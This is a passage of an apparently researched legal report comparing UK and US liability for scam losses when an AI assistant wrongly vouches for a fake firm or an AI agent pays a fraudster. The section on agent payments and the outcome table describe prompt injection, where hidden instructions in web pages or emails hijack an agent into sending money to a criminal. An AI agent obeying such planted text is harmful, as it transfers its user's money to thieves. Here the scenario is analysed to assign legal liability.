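The exception does not apply to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator uses the definition from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms. Under that definition, a vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Relying on an assistant would not make a person vulnerable, but a condition such as dementia might, and it might also explain why they relied on the assistant so heavily. In Frontier Economics' sample, banks classed 17 per cent of claims as coming from vulnerable customers, but the share at individual firms ranged from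 2 to 38 per cent. The regulator also says that repeatedly falling for similar scams may be a sign of vulnerability, which banks should not mistake for gross negligence.

### When the assistant contradicts the bank

Suppose that in Case A the bank warns the customer before the £10,000 leaves the account. The customer asks an assistant about the firm, the assistant says it is genuine, and the customer pays.

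Under the Payment Systems Regulator's guidance, a customer who gets a second opinion after a warning and then pays will usually not have been grossly negligent. Having regard to a warning means taking account of it and weighing it before deciding, and seeking a second opinion does that. The regulator also tells banks that paying after a warning is not automatically gross negligence. Banks should consider how specific and certain the warning was, how complex the scam was, how far the fraudster had manipulated the victim, and whether the customer has a history of similar claims.

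The assistant's answer isn't on that list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the answer helps to show how careless the customer was. A customer who described the whole approach, mentioned the bank's warning and received a clear answer has a good case. The case is weaker if the customer typed only the firm's name, or ignored a statement in the answer that the assistant could not verify the firm.

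A bank has a stronger defence when it knew something the assistant could not have known. In the case behind *DRN 5921243*, which predates the current rules, a payment firm restricted a customer's account and told him that his transactions were highly likely to be part of a scam, and that another customer who had attempted very similar ones had confirmed it. He then opened an account at another bank and sent the scammers a further £20,000. A customer who dismissed such a warning because a chatbot had described the company's website as convincing could well be grossly negligent.

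Even then, the bank has to explain why it let the payment go through. The law now allows a bank to hold a payment for up to four working days when it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, as Tenet Law's *The FOS and interpretation of gross negligence* describes, and the regulator expects banks to consider whether they should have paused it. If a bank says the fraud was obvious, the customer can reply that the bank should have used that power.

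As of early December 2026, no published Financial Ombudsman decision appears to mention advice from an AI assistant, so it is uncertain how an ombudsman would weigh it. Older cases are only a partial guide because the rules changed in 2024. In *DRN 5487134*, which concerned a loss before that change, an investigator considered whether the customer had a reasonable basis for believing the investment was genuine. An assistant's answer would have been direct evidence on that question. For later losses, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) narrows the inquiry to the four duties, so the customer's reasons for trusting the firm matter only if the customer also disregarded a proper warning.

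The outcome of a claim may depend more on which bank the victim uses than on anything the assistant wrote. Most larger firms refuse fewer than 1 per cent of claims for lack of caution, or none, but one refused 32 per cent. Another told regulators that it had never refused a claim on this ground because the threshold was so high. Among firms that do refuse, the most common reason is that the customer did not answer requests for information, which has nothing to do with how the customer behaved before paying.

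### How many victims get their money back

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that consumers made about 438,300 claims between October 2024 and March 2026, of which banks judged 301,500 to be reimbursable. Victims received £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in the reimbursable scams. Banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days and refused 3 per cent, or about 13,000, because the customer had not taken enough care.

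The 88 per cent figure leaves out the 136,800 claims that banks judged not to be reimbursable, nearly a third of the total. Some of those were never scams, and others were scams that the rules don't cover. UK Finance's figures for 2025, which are broader and can include international payments, show £320 million returned of the £500 million that individuals lost, or 64 per cent. Frontier Economics also found that the share of money reimbursed in confirmed scams ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, though it warns that some of the gap comes from how firms record claims.

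The average refund is about £1,050, so Case A is roughly ten times that size. Larger claims take longer. In Frontier Economics' data, banks closed 78 per cent of claims within five business days, but those claims made up only 60 per cent of the total value.

### Changes under consultation

The rules may change in 2027. In its roadmap, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) promised a formal consultation in December 2026, but does not appear to have published it by 5 December. It plans to cover claims that banks can't resolve in 35 business days and the treatment of investment returns that victims received before the scam collapsed. It will also consider whether banks need clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and transfers to a customer's own account. New guidance on caution would be the obvious place to explain how banks should treat a customer who relied on an AI assistant.

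The regulator will also consult on collecting annual data about the platforms and services that fraudsters use most to reach victims. If that data included AI assistants, it would begin to fill the gap in UK Finance's statistics. The regulator expects to publish its decisions in May 2027 and to bring in changes within six months. It may be winding down by then, because the UK government plans to abolish it and give its work to the FCA (*A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation*, 2026).

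HM Treasury's consultation *Modernising payment services regulation* (2026), which ran from July to 6 October, acknowledges that the Payment Services Regulations predate AI and may not suit payments made by AI agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. These questions are relevant to Case B but do not help the victim in Case A. The consultation's proposals on agents do not yet specify who should bear the loss when an agent pays a fraudster, and *Payments View* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, found them short on detail.

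## Claiming from banks in the United States

In the US, people who send money to a fraudster themselves usually have no right to get it back from a bank. Customers have much stronger rights if the fraudster got into their account and took the money, and they usually lose no more than $50 if they report the theft quickly. The victim in Case A sent the money, so they would normally bear the whole $10,000 loss, whereas a British victim would normally lose £100 or less.

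### Unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from personal accounts. Training slides from the National Adult Protective Services Association, NAPSA (2025), list as covered debit cards, Zelle, apps that hold a balance (such as PayPal and Cash App), and ACH transfers, the bank payments commonly used for wages and bills. Credit cards and wire transfers have their own rules.

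The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, explain that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. A father who lends his son a debit card and PIN can't call the son's purchases unauthorised unless he had already told the bank that the son no longer had permission. The same exclusion could affect people who give an AI agent access to their account. Major banks are trying to prevent such access, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

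### Reporting a loss

The customer can report an unauthorised transfer in person, by phone or in writing. They are guaranteed an investigation if they report it within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. British victims of APP fraud have 13 months.

The bank must then investigate promptly. It can't wait for the customer to send more information, or insist that the customer contact the merchant first. If it needs more than 10 business days, it generally has to credit the disputed amount to the account while it investigates, with interest if the account earns any. Bank examiners often find that banks pay this credit late or leave out the interest, according to *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*. The investigation can last up to 45 days in most cases and 90 for new accounts, according to PolicyRisk, a website that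 summarises US law. The bank then has three business days to report the result and one business day to correct any error.

If a customer denies that a transfer was authorised, the bank must prove that it was, under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §1693g*. The bank must also make a reasonable search of its own records. In 2019 the CFPB found that one institution had failed to make such a search because it automatically rejected disputes from customers who had dealt with the same merchant before. That finding could help a victim who sent a fake investment firm two payments and then discovered that the firm had taken a third, because the first two payments do not prove that the victim authorised the third.

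A customer can sue a bank that wrongly refuses a claim, but the bank has a defence if it made an honest mistake. In November 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that this defence covers mistakes of fact as well as clerical errors. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newman v. JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2025), the defence protected JPMorgan from liability for initially failing to return the disputed money.

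### How much the customer bears

The customer's share of the loss depends mainly on how soon they tell the bank. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) describes three tiers of liability for losses involving a lost or stolen access device.

Suppose a caller tricks a customer into revealing their login on a Monday, and the customer realises this the same evening. The caller takes $10,000 on Tuesday and, if nobody has blocked the account, another $3,000 on Friday.

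| When the customer tells the bank | Total stolen | Customer bears | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, within two business days | $10,000 | $50 | $9,950 |
| The following Monday | $13,000 | $500 | $12,500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent the statement, and after the caller has taken a further $4,000 outside the 60 days | $17,000 | $4,500 | $12,500 |

The two higher figures apply only if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. If the caller had made only one transfer, of $10,000, a customer who waited three weeks to report it would still owe only $50. The bank must also extend the deadlines for customers with a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay.

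When no access device was involved, the first two tiers do not apply, so the customer owes nothing for transfers in the first 60 days after the statement. The major card networks also typically promise that customers will not be liable for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exceptions.

Carelessness doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. A bank can't change this by contract, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) voids any waiver of the customer's rights.

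### Sharing a login and sending the money

A transfer can count as unauthorised when a fraudster makes it with a login they tricked someone into revealing. The CFPB gives the example of a caller who pretends to be from the consumer's bank and obtains a password, a texted confirmation code or a debit card number. The exclusion for access devices the consumer has "furnished" does not apply, because the caller obtained the device through fraud. Courts have applied this rule even when the customer handed over access voluntarily, and National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* cites Green v. Capital One, a federal case in New York, as an example.

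If the same caller persuades the customer to send the money through Zelle, the transfer isn't unauthorised, because the customer initiated it. In Cook v. USAA (2023), which ALFA International summarises, a scammer tricked a customer into sending money from his account, and the bank declined to investigate. The court dismissed the customer's claim because an authorised payment was not an "error" under EFTA, so the bank had no duty to investigate it.

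A customer who reads out a code to a thief and promptly reports the resulting $10,000 theft bears $50 of the loss, but a customer who is tricked into sending the thief $10,000 bears all of it.

Some frauds are harder to classify. Suppose the fake firm in Case A asks for the customer's bank details and collects the $10,000 itself. The customer can argue that the firm obtained those details by fraud, which would make the transfer unauthorised. The bank can reply that the customer agreed to that exact payment and so gave the firm actual authority. The victim should tell the bank who initiated the transfer and how the firm got the bank details, because the bank is more likely to refuse a claim if the victim reports only "I paid a fake investment firm".

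Remote-access software causes similar problems. In a Maine case, a fraudster persuaded a credit union member to install it and set up online banking, then moved money between her home equity credit line, savings and checking accounts. Orrick's *District court narrows consumer’s fraud claims against credit union* (2026) reports that a federal court dismissed some of her claims in January 2026 and let others proceed.

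### Whether the CFPB's guidance still stands

The CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance since early 2025, but apparently not the FAQs. They were still on its website in June 2026, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on 2 April 2026, does not list them as withdrawn. *Withdrawal of Regulatory Guidance, Interpretive Rules, and Other Documents* (Azel, Olivestone and Zaldivar, 2025) found that the EFTA documents among the 67 withdrawn in May 2025 concerned overdrafts and international remittances. The CFPB said then that it would continue its review, so a bank or victim relying on the FAQs should check that they are still posted.

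Withdrawing the FAQs would have a limited effect because the rule about access obtained through fraud is in the official commentary to Regulation E, which the FAQs only explain and apply.

Some commentators object to the rule itself. In *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute on 30 November, Singleton (2026) discusses a recent EFTA case that raises the question of whether a bank must cover such a loss when it did nothing wrong.

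### Why the assistant's answer makes no difference

Whether a transfer is unauthorised depends on who initiated it and whether they had authority, regardless of why the customer trusted the payee. If an assistant tells a customer that an investment firm is genuine and the customer then pays it, the customer has authorised the payment, just as they would have on a friend's advice.

Relying on the assistant's answer doesn't count against the customer either. Suppose an assistant wrongly confirms that a caller's number belongs to the customer's bank, and the customer reads out a passcode that the caller uses to take $10,000. The limits above still apply, however foolish it was to rely on a chatbot. Two people who get equally bad answers from the same assistant can therefore have very different losses, $50 for one and $10,000 for the other.

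EFTA is unlikely to help a bank that refunds a customer in this situation recover the money from the AI company. Michigan First Credit Union sued T-Mobile to recover its losses after criminals persuaded the carrier to transfer customers' phone numbers (SIM-swapping). *Sixth Circuit dismisses Michigan First Credit Union’s cellphone scam lawsuit* (ABA Banking Journal, 2024) reports that a federal appeals court unanimously rejected the credit union's claim for contribution under EFTA and the equivalent Michigan law. An AI company that gave a customer a wrong phone number is less directly involved in the theft than T-Mobile was, since T-Mobile controlled the numbers.

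### Wire transfers and New York v. Citibank

Banks use wire transfers for large, urgent payments such as a deposit on a house. States regulate them by adopting Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Under the test described in Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025), the customer generally bears the loss from an unauthorised wire if the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith.

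Customers can bear much larger losses when Regulation E does not apply. In one case, a fraudster posing as a bank representative persuaded a customer's spouse to complete identity checks, which allowed a $110,000 wire to leave the couple's account. Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies to Consumer Wire Transfers* reports that a California court dismissed the EFTA claim on the ground that the Act does not cover wires. If the fraudster had taken the money through Zelle, the couple could have argued that they were liable for only $50.

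New York's attorney general has sued Citibank, accusing it of failing to protect customers from online thieves and refusing to reimburse them. CFPB's *Banks’ responsibility for scams* describes one of the alleged thefts, in which a scammer changed a customer's online password, moved money from her savings to her checking account and wired out $40,000.

The dispute is about whether an online wire is one transfer or several. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire Transfers* (2026), New York argues that the bank first debits the customer's account in a transfer that EFTA covers, and that only the later wire between banks is exempt. Citibank argues that the whole process is a single exempt wire. The statute's wording gives New York some support, because the exemption refers narrowly to transfers that financial institutions make over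 interbank services. Decades of practice support Citibank. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025) says the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and consumer groups had all repeatedly accepted that EFTA did not cover wires.

In January 2025 the trial judge, Oetken, let the EFTA claims over these payment orders go ahead in *Opinion and Order*. In September 2025 the Second Circuit agreed to hear Citibank's appeal before any trial, and it heard argument on 6 April 2026. Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, reports that the judges seemed receptive to Citibank's position, though questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the result. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

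A victory for New York would help people whose accounts were raided, but not someone in Case A who wired the $10,000 personally, because a wire the customer ordered would still be authorised.

### Case A compared with the UK

The table covers cases where the customer reports the loss promptly. The UK entries also require that the payment qualifies under the reimbursement rules and that the customer was not grossly negligent.

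| How the 10,000 leaves the account | US customer bears | UK customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sends an instant transfer to the fake firm | $10,000 | £100 at most |
| A fraudster tricks the customer out of a login and sends an instant transfer | $50 at most | Little or nothing |
| A fraudster tricks the customer out of a login and sends a wire | Up to $10,000, unless New York wins | Little or nothing |

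The two countries differ most in Case A, the first row. A British bank can argue that the customer was careless, but it has to prove gross negligence. An American bank doesn't need that argument, because the customer has no claim under Regulation E.

American banks sometimes refund people who sent the money themselves. Private network rules can give customers more protection than Regulation E, and a bank can make a goodwill payment. But the reimbursement rate in the Senate investigation of Zelle's largest banks was 12 per cent, whereas individuals in the UK got back 64 per cent of their losses in 2025. The first figure counts cases and the second counts money, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain it.

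The same investigation's figure for unauthorised payments, 38 per cent, is harder to interpret. Banks may have disproved claims from customers who had made the payments themselves, but they may also have refused people who were entitled to a refund. Since the bank has the burden of proof, a customer who is refused should ask for the documents behind the decision, which the bank must provide.

### Lawsuits over payments that customers sent

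People who sent the money themselves must base their claims on law other than Regulation E. In Maas v. PNC, Jeffrey Maas, 76, is suing the bank over $390,000 he lost to a scam involving gold coins and a fake bill for antivirus software. PNC says it had no obligation to step in. Place (2026) reports in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* that a state judge has let the lawsuit go forward, which means only that Maas may try to prove his case.

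Other courts have been less receptive. A federal judge in New York dismissed a similar claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. The plaintiff said Citibank had ignored red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts.

An assistant's reassurance could matter in lawsuits like these, because the customer has to show that the bank's failure to act caused the loss. A bank might argue that its questions would not have stopped someone whom a chatbot had already convinced. British ombudsmen have reasoned similarly about customers who had done their own research. Few lawyers would take such a difficult $10,000 claim anyway.

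State governments can sue on behalf of many victims at once. New York has accused Early Warning Services, the company that runs Zelle, of enabling more than $1 billion in scams, and in July 2026 a state judge refused to dismiss the case (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). According to *纽约法官拒Zelle驳回欺诈诉讼 七大银行被追责* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, New York alleges that the company rushed Zelle's launch in 2017 and did not adopt basic safeguards until 2023, four years after they were first proposed. The judge thought that advertising Zelle as safe and backed by banks may have misled consumers. The company says that fraud on Zelle is rare and that it will appeal.

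This case could help people in Case A more than the Citibank case could. It concerns how the company designed and advertised Zelle, and the alleged frauds include payments that impostors persuaded customers to send. But the case is at an early stage, and the CFPB dropped its own lawsuit against Early Warning Services and three large banks in March 2025.

### Credit cards and Case C

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. A cardholder owes no more than $50 for unauthorised use and can dispute it whenever they discover it. Regulation Z also treats goods that never arrive as a billing error, so the cardholder can dispute the payment even though they authorised it.

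In Case C, a person who paid the cloned shop $180 by credit card should therefore get it all back. NAPSA's slides explain that the customer must write to the card issuer's address for billing errors within 60 days of the charge first appearing on a statement. A phone call may not preserve this right. The deadline gives the criminal a reason to promise delivery in ten weeks, since a customer who waits may miss it. Waiting on an assistant's advice would not extend the deadline.

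Someone who paid by debit card has weaker rights, because they authorised the payment and Regulation E does not count goods that never arrive as an error. They can still ask the bank for a chargeback, which will often succeed. Zelle would be the worst choice, because the person would probably lose the whole $180, rather than just an excess of up to £100 as in the UK.

If the criminal also uses the card details for other purchases, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for them. A debit card holder falls under the Regulation E limits, or owes nothing if the network's zero-liability promise applies. Customers should report these purchases separately from the missing goods, because the rules and deadlines differ.

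As in the UK, the card issuer or the shop's bank bears the loss, and the AI company that supplied the link pays nothing.

### Proposals to cover induced payments

Consumer groups want Congress and regulators to protect people whom fraudsters trick into paying. In comments to federal agencies in September 2025, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argued that making payment systems responsible for fraud on their networks would encourage them to prevent more of it. It also wanted regulators to scrutinize the banks that receive stolen money more closely. Regulation E, unlike UK rules, does not require receiving banks to share a victim's loss.

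The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill, would have extended EFTA to payments that fraudsters trick consumers into making, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. No such law appears to have passed since. The CFPB doesn't seem likely to act either, because the Regulation E projects that ABA Banking Journal (2026) lists from the agency's July 2026 agenda concern remittances and prepaid accounts.

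## Losses when the AI agent makes the payment itself

In Case B, an AI agent with access to someone's account sends 10,000 to a fake investment firm. An American user will probably bear the whole loss, as in Case A, because US law generally makes people responsible for payments by anyone they have given access to their account. A British user can usually get a refund if they chose the firm themselves, but it is less clear whether they can if the agent chose it.

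Several large US banks rewrote their terms in late 2026 to make customers bear fraud losses when an AI agent makes the payment. The new terms change less than they appear to, because they can't override customers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA).

### Giving someone else access to an account

Regulation E's exclusion for access devices that a consumer has given to someone else lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. A login counts as an access device, and the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* includes a username and password in its definition.

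The official commentary on Regulation E applies the exclusion even to people who go beyond their instructions. If someone lends a colleague a debit card to withdraw $100 and the colleague withdraws $600, the bank can't know what they agreed, and the cardholder bears the whole $600.

The customer's losses can therefore depend heavily on when they notify the bank. Suppose an agent sends $10,000 to a fraudster on Monday, the customer tells the bank on Tuesday that the agent no longer has permission, and the agent sends another $2,000 on Wednesday. If the exclusion covers agents, the customer bears the first payment and the bank bears the second. Disconnecting the agent in the AI company's app does not notify the bank, so the customer should disconnect the agent, notify the bank and change the password.

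### How lawyers apply the rule to software

The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled how losses are divided between customers and banks. According to its *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, customers bear the losses when they give their login or card details to another person or an AI, unless they had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The firm expects the harder disputes to be between customers and the companies that provide the agents.

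The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes only that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes, although a firm rule making them liable would favour the retail banks the association represents. It also concludes that it is uncertain how existing protections apply to payments made by agents. Financial services lawyers quoted by Law360 also expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

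Customers could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because an AI agent is not a person, but this helps them only if the fraudster initiated the payment. The exclusion covers transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the access device, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which, read literally, leaves out software. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, so if the agent isn't a person, someone else must have initiated the payment. If the customer did, using the agent as a tool, the payment was authorised. If the AI company did, the exclusion applies because the customer gave the company the access device.

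A payment made by an AI agent could plausibly count as unauthorized when a fraudster hijacks the agent. Web pages and emails can contain hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's, which is called prompt injection. If such an instruction makes the agent send $10,000 to a criminal, the criminal has in effect operated the account through the agent, and the customer never gave the criminal access. A court would have to extend the existing rule on access obtained by fraud slightly, because the criminal uses the customer's means of access without holding it.

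Case B is different because the fake firm merely convinces the agent, which pays the firm it meant to pay and is wrong only about who runs it. If a human assistant with the customer's login had fallen for the same website, the customer would bear the loss, and it is hard to see why the customer should be better off because the assistant was software.

Customers may also argue that they never intended the payment. This argument is weak if they handed over a full login, since the exclusion applies even when the person given access exceeds their authority. It is much stronger if they connected the agent through a read-only link. They then let the agent see balances but never gave it a means of making transfers, so any payment that goes through must result from some other failure.

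The burden of proof, which lies with the bank, may help customers more than any of these arguments. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, an Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. One executive said the bank struggled to distinguish an agent the customer had let in from one that had broken in. Such a bank may find it hard to prove that a payment came from the customer's own agent rather than from a thief with the same password. The AI company's logs could settle the matter, but the bank doesn't have them.

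### The terms that banks changed

The new Section 15 of Wells Fargo's Online Access Agreement, in force since 24 November 2026, covers AI agents that other companies run. According to the bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests through such an agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes firmer wording from the section itself, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", without further checks by the bank. According to Faisal, the section covers roughly 70 million digital customers.

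The approach resembles the bank's existing policy on human delegates. Under the May agreement, a delegate's transactions count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer withdraws permission and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. The customer is solely responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law", an important qualification for consumers with EFTA rights.

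Citi, Citibank's parent company, added a similar section to its online user agreement in November (Citi, 2026). The section cautions customers against using outside agents and makes them responsible for what the agents do. According to a report on the Korean news site Wikitree, customers are responsible even for losses after someone hacks the agent (송, 2026). JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had changed their terms earlier, followed by PNC and Citizens, according to the same report.

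| Bank | Position on outside AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Treats the agent's instructions as the customer's own, and may block some agents |
| Citibank | Cautions against using agents, restricts their access and makes the customer responsible for them, even after a hack |
| JPMorgan Chase | Restricts agents and tells customers not to give anyone their username and password |
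| Bank of America | Has changed its terms and restricts agents |
| PNC and Citizens | Have changed their terms to address agents |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking agents from its platforms |

The word "unauthorised" can mislead customers because it can mean different things in a bank's terms and in Regulation E. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* count using AI agents to get round the bank's restrictions as unauthorised entry into its systems, which is a breach of the website's rules. Under Regulation E, whether a transfer is unauthorised depends on whether the customer gave someone authority to make it. A bank's ban on an agent therefore doesn't make the agent's payment an unauthorised transfer. It also doesn't increase the customer's liability, because Regulation E's limits don't depend on whether the customer followed the bank's rules.

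Several of these banks are building AI assistants of their own, according to *Bankerna*, a report in the Swedish business publication Realtid (Colliander, 2026). A customer who uses the bank's own agent has not given an outsider access. If the agent paid the wrong party, the customer could argue that the bank had made an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E treats as an error the bank must correct. That argument is less convincing if the customer had asked the agent to pay the fake firm by name.

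On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable for AI agents.

### Whether the new terms are valid

EFTA voids any waiver of the rights it gives customers, so the effect of a term such as Section 15 depends on what those rights are.

If the customer gave the agent a login and the agent paid a fake firm, Regulation E probably leaves the loss with the customer, so a contract term making the customer liable adds little. If a thief steals the login from the AI company and empties the account, the transfer is unauthorised because the customer never gave the thief access. A customer who reports the theft promptly owes at most $50, and a term charging them the full $10,000 would be void for any amount above the legal limit.

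Liability is disputed when an agent is hijacked. The bank would argue that its term is an agreement about how much authority the customer gives the agent, not a waiver. But if a bank could define authority that broadly, it could treat any thief as the customer's authorised agent, and the statutory limits would have no effect. The customer seems to have the better argument, although it is untested.

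The terms may still matter in practice. A customer who reads in Wells Fargo's terms that agent payments are "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never make a claim. The bank's May agreement also sends most disputes to private arbitration and waives class actions, so courts may have few chances to rule on the question. Contract terms carry more weight outside EFTA, for example when a small business's agent orders a wire transfer, because, as Goodwin notes, the rules on wires let the bank and its customer agree on a security procedure in advance.

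### Recording what the user approved

Technology companies and payment networks are trying to reduce these disputes by recording exactly what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records that let anyone check who approved them and whether they have been altered since.

If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs for those items at that price from that shop. If the user will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as buying a particular pair of boots if the price falls below $120 before Friday. The agent may buy only when the conditions are met. The protocol can also signal to the card network and issuer that an agent was involved, which ordinary card data doesn't show.

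According to Goodwin's June 2026 description, Visa requires the firm that provides the agent to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce spending controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Registration helps a bank distinguish a known agent from a stranger with the customer's card number. A provider that follows the rules is protected from network fines, but a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

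These rules do not cover every payment. Visa's rules apply to its own network, so they would not cover a Zelle transfer like the one in Case B. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use new payment systems, including ones based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' refund rights. Banks earn fees from card payments, so they have an interest in making that argument, but the risk is real. An agent that avoids a card to save its user $3 could leave them without the chargeback that would have recovered $180.

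| Dispute | What a signed record can settle |
|---|---|
| The customer denies approving anything | Whether the approval came from the customer's device |
| The agent spent $300 against a $200 limit | That the agent exceeded its authority |
| The shop charged more than the agreed price | What the customer and the shop agreed |
| The agent booked a flight connection that was too short | Only that the booking met the conditions the customer had stated |
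| Hidden instructions hijacked the agent, which stayed within its limits | Only that the payment was within the limits |
| The agent stayed within its limits but paid a fraudster | Only that the payment was within the limits |

Lawyers at Goodwin give the hypothetical example of an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the customer stated, but with only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never said the connection had to be long enough, because a person booking the ticket would have assumed it.

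Another assumption of the same kind is that the payee must be genuine. Suppose the user in Case B signs a mandate to put up to $10,000 into a savings product that pays at least 4 per cent. A fake firm offering 6 per cent on a $10,000 deposit meets both conditions. Conditions on price or return may even favour fraudsters, who can promise any figure because they will never have to honour it.

Limits on the payee work better. The user could let the agent pay only firms on an approved list or require it to ask before paying anyone new. A $500 cap on first payments would reduce the loss in Case B from $10,000 to $500. Goodwin also recommends that agents pause for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual. But a person who confirms because the agent has vouched for the firm is in the same position as the victim in Case A.

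The record can also hurt the victim. A signed approval for $10,000 helps the bank prove that the payment was authorised, even when the same record supports a claim against the AI company.

### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form that the payer and the bank had agreed. The bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the right credentials.

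The regulations also generally require strong customer authentication for online payments. The bank must check two independent things, such as a password and a fingerprint, and the approval must apply to a specific amount and payee. An agent can therefore prepare the £10,000 transfer, but the account holder must normally approve it in the bank's app. That approval authorises the payment, which makes Case B much the same as Case A. Agents have more freedom where exemptions apply, such as for small payments and trusted payees.

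Some people will give the agent their passcodes to avoid these interruptions. If the agent then makes a payment they did not consent to, they can usually lose at most £35, but they can be liable for the full loss if they were grossly negligent in protecting their credentials. To show gross negligence, a bank would probably cite its warnings against sharing passcodes.

AI companies that want to start payments from customers' bank accounts can do so more safely by becoming authorised payment initiation providers, which the FCA regulates. If a provider starts an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. This is one of the few rules that could pass a loss on to an AI company without the customer having to sue it.

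The UK is also preparing for banks to offer their own agents. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA ahead of trials with retail customers. The regulator intended to apply its consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first, and its rules on the personal responsibility of senior managers. Neither determines whether the customer consented to a particular payment. HM Treasury's consultation on payment services has only begun to consider that question.

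The British regulations were based on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has a similar consent test and a limit of €50 instead of £35. But EU victims who authorise a payment lack the broad right to reimbursement that British victims have, so it matters much more to them whether an agent's payment had their consent.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 also deals with contracts that AI agents make. It is a consumer law covering dealings between consumers and traders, and Parliament and the member states must still agree on it. Such rules could help someone whose agent bought the wrong thing from a genuine shop. They would do little in Case B, where the trader is a criminal, because a right to cancel the contract does not help if nobody will return the money.

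### The outcome of Case B

How much of the 10,000 the user would bear depends on what they told the agent to do and on how the fraudster reached the agent. The table shows the amounts, assuming prompt reporting and an instant bank transfer. The US columns also assume that the agent had the user's login.

| What happened | Under the US banks' new terms | Regulation E, as banks would read it | Regulation E, as consumer advocates could argue | UK rules |
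|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the agent to pay this firm | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | £100 at most |
| The user told the agent to find a good home for savings, and it chose the firm | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50 at most, but the argument is weak | £100 at most, or up to £10,000 if the bank shows that nobody deceived the user |
| Hidden instructions made the agent pay | $10,000 | $10,000 | $50 at most, with a better argument | £35 at most, unless the user was grossly negligent with their credentials |

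In the first row, the agent only carries out the user's decision. The American user has authorised the payment and bears the whole loss. The British user is a victim of APP fraud and can claim as in Case A.

The second row is the hardest for the UK. The reimbursement rules define a scam as one in which a fraudster deceives a consumer into transferring money. If the agent found the firm, relied on its website and paid it through an exemption from authentication, the bank could say that the fraudster had deceived only software. The user would reply that a lie to their agent was a lie to them, as it would be with a human agent. They could add that if they did not authorise the payment, the bank must refund it as unauthorised. To avoid paying under either set of rules, the bank would have to persuade an ombudsman both that the user consented to a payment they had never heard of and that nobody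 deceived them into making it.

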